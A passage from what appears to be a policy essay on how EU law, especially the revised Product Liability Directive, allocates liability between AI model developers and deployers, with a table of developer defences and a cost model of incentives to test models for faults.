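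A supplier that has ruled out high-risk use doesn't have to help the new provider, and this exception comes close to what the objection describes. A supplier could rule out high-risk use in one sentence of its terms, sell to a company that it knows makes hiring software, and owe that company no help. The exception is reasonable for a supplier that really does prevent high-risk use, but it would be fairer to withhold it from one that profits from such a sale. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so nobody will see how the exception works in practice until at least December 2027.

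Other duties stay with the developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four that signatories must assign within their own organisations for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers can't meet these commitments by giving customers documentation.

The revised Product Liability Directive is the EU's most direct answer to the objection. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A foundation model inside a medical chatbot would probably count as a component, in which case an injured patient could claim the full amount from either the chatbot's maker or the model's developer. The directive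 limits most of the excuses a developer might give:

| The developer's argument | How the directive treats it |
|---|---|
| We published a warning | A warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe |
| The hospital ignored our warning | This doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient |
| The patient ignored our warning | A court may reduce the compensation if the patient was at fault |
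| Our contract makes the customer responsible | The contract can't limit the patient's claim |
| We didn't know about the fault | This is a defence only if the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the fault |
| The fault appeared after an update | This is no defence if the developer controlled the update |
| The chatbot's design caused the fault | This is a defence if the developer can prove it |

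The last defence gives developers a good reason to write precise documentation. If a developer told the chatbot's maker that the model had failed in triage tests, and the maker used it for triage without any checks, the developer could reasonably argue that the chatbot's design was to blame. National law also lets the companies sue each other over who finally pays. A large developer may therefore still be able to use a contract to shift the cost to a small customer, but not to the patient.

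The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this from "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th outside both the old rules and the new ones. EU countries have until 9 December to change their national laws. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October but Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. Austria's delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law.

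The directive entitles people to compensation only for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data. A candidate who misses out on a job because of a biased hiring tool, or a customer who loses money because of a faulty agent, has to rely on other laws. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a model released this way into its product, that company, rather than the model's creator, is liable for the model's defects.

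Developers can also avoid liability by proving that they never put the product on the market or into service, which may exclude some models that cause damage during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible at that stage. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October in which Socialist and Green members called for new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

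### Records that count against the developer

Disclosure can also make it harder for developers to avoid responsibility. If a developer tells hospitals that its model misses symptoms when a patient's relative writes the message, the developer can't later claim it didn't know.

Published information also helps people obtain private documents. Under the directive, a court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. A patient who knows only that a chatbot gave bad advice may struggle to meet this requirement, but a published test that found the same failure could be enough. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If the developer doesn't hand over the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves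 otherwise.

People who are harmed have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. A developer might argue that the three years began when it published the test result. Courts should be sceptical of this argument if the result was in a technical report that no patient would read.

Developers can respond to this by not looking for faults. Suppose the developer in the triage example can spend 1,000 units to find out whether its model is the bad one, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is. If it is liable only for faults it knows about, it pays nothing as long as it doesn't test. Testing the model, and repairing it if necessary, would cost 1,000 + 0.3 × 10,000 = 4,000 units on average, so the developer is better off not testing.

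Suppose instead that the developer has to pay for the extra misses in the bad case whether or not it knew about them. Without a test, no hospital gets a warning or hires a second reader, so the developer expects to pay 0.3 × 80 × 500 = 12,000 units. Testing would cost it much less. This is why it matters that the directive's standard is what a developer could have discovered, not what it knew. The Restatement similarly holds manufacturers responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed.

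The calculation assumes that victims sue and win. Many patients will never learn that a model overlooked a symptom. If only a quarter of the misses led to payments, the developer would expect to pay 3,000 units and would again prefer not to test. The directive doesn't help patients who never suspect the model, but it makes winning somewhat easier for those who sue. If a case is so technical that proving the defect would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, and the developer can then try to rebut it.

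The law can also avoid punishing developers for fixing their models. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because its maker later released a better version.

### Which duties need to go together

In keeping with the Delphi researchers' advice, a duty to warn should add to the developer's other duties, not replace them. Three additions would deal with most of the problems above.

The first is a required test of the model's miss rate before release, run by the developer or an independent evaluator. The developer then can't avoid liability by staying ignorant of the miss rate. This matters most where victims are unlikely to sue.

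Even after a test finds a fault, the developer may not fix it, because warning everyone may be cheaper. The developer therefore also needs to meet a minimum standard for faults it can fix centrally, like the floor on the developer in the game. For example, a regulator might require a triage model to miss no more than 20 urgent messages in 1,000, and require the developer to disclose where the remaining misses occur. A badly set standard might keep a useful model off the market, but without one, hospitals with little bargaining power may have to pay for second readers indefinitely.

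The last addition is liability that the developer can't remove with a warning or a contract. It gives the developer a reason to look for faults that the required test doesn't cover. But it does little about harms that the law doesn't compensate, such as a hospital's spending on second readers, so it can't replace the minimum standard.

Deployers should have duties too, but only for what they control and what they know or could reasonably find out. A hospital is responsible for how many nurses check its messages. It would be unfair to blame it for a weakness that the developer knew about and didn't disclose, especially since the EU's documentation form for downstream companies has no field for error rates. Brown adds that deployers need a way to report problems to the supplier that can fix them. If a hospital reports a problem and the developer only adds another line to its warning, the report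 becomes evidence that the developer knew about the problem.

California's SB 53 has only part of this combination, because it lets developers choose their own safety thresholds. The EU has stronger liability rules, at least for injuries. Its powers to restrict or recall a model could also work as a minimum standard if the AI Office is willing to use them.

Some warnings about AI risks are meant to pass on responsibility. A developer can't stop every criminal from using its model to imitate a bank customer's voice, especially if the model's weights are open. Once the bank knows how convincing the imitations are, it should cover the losses if it keeps releasing money to anyone who sounds like the customer.
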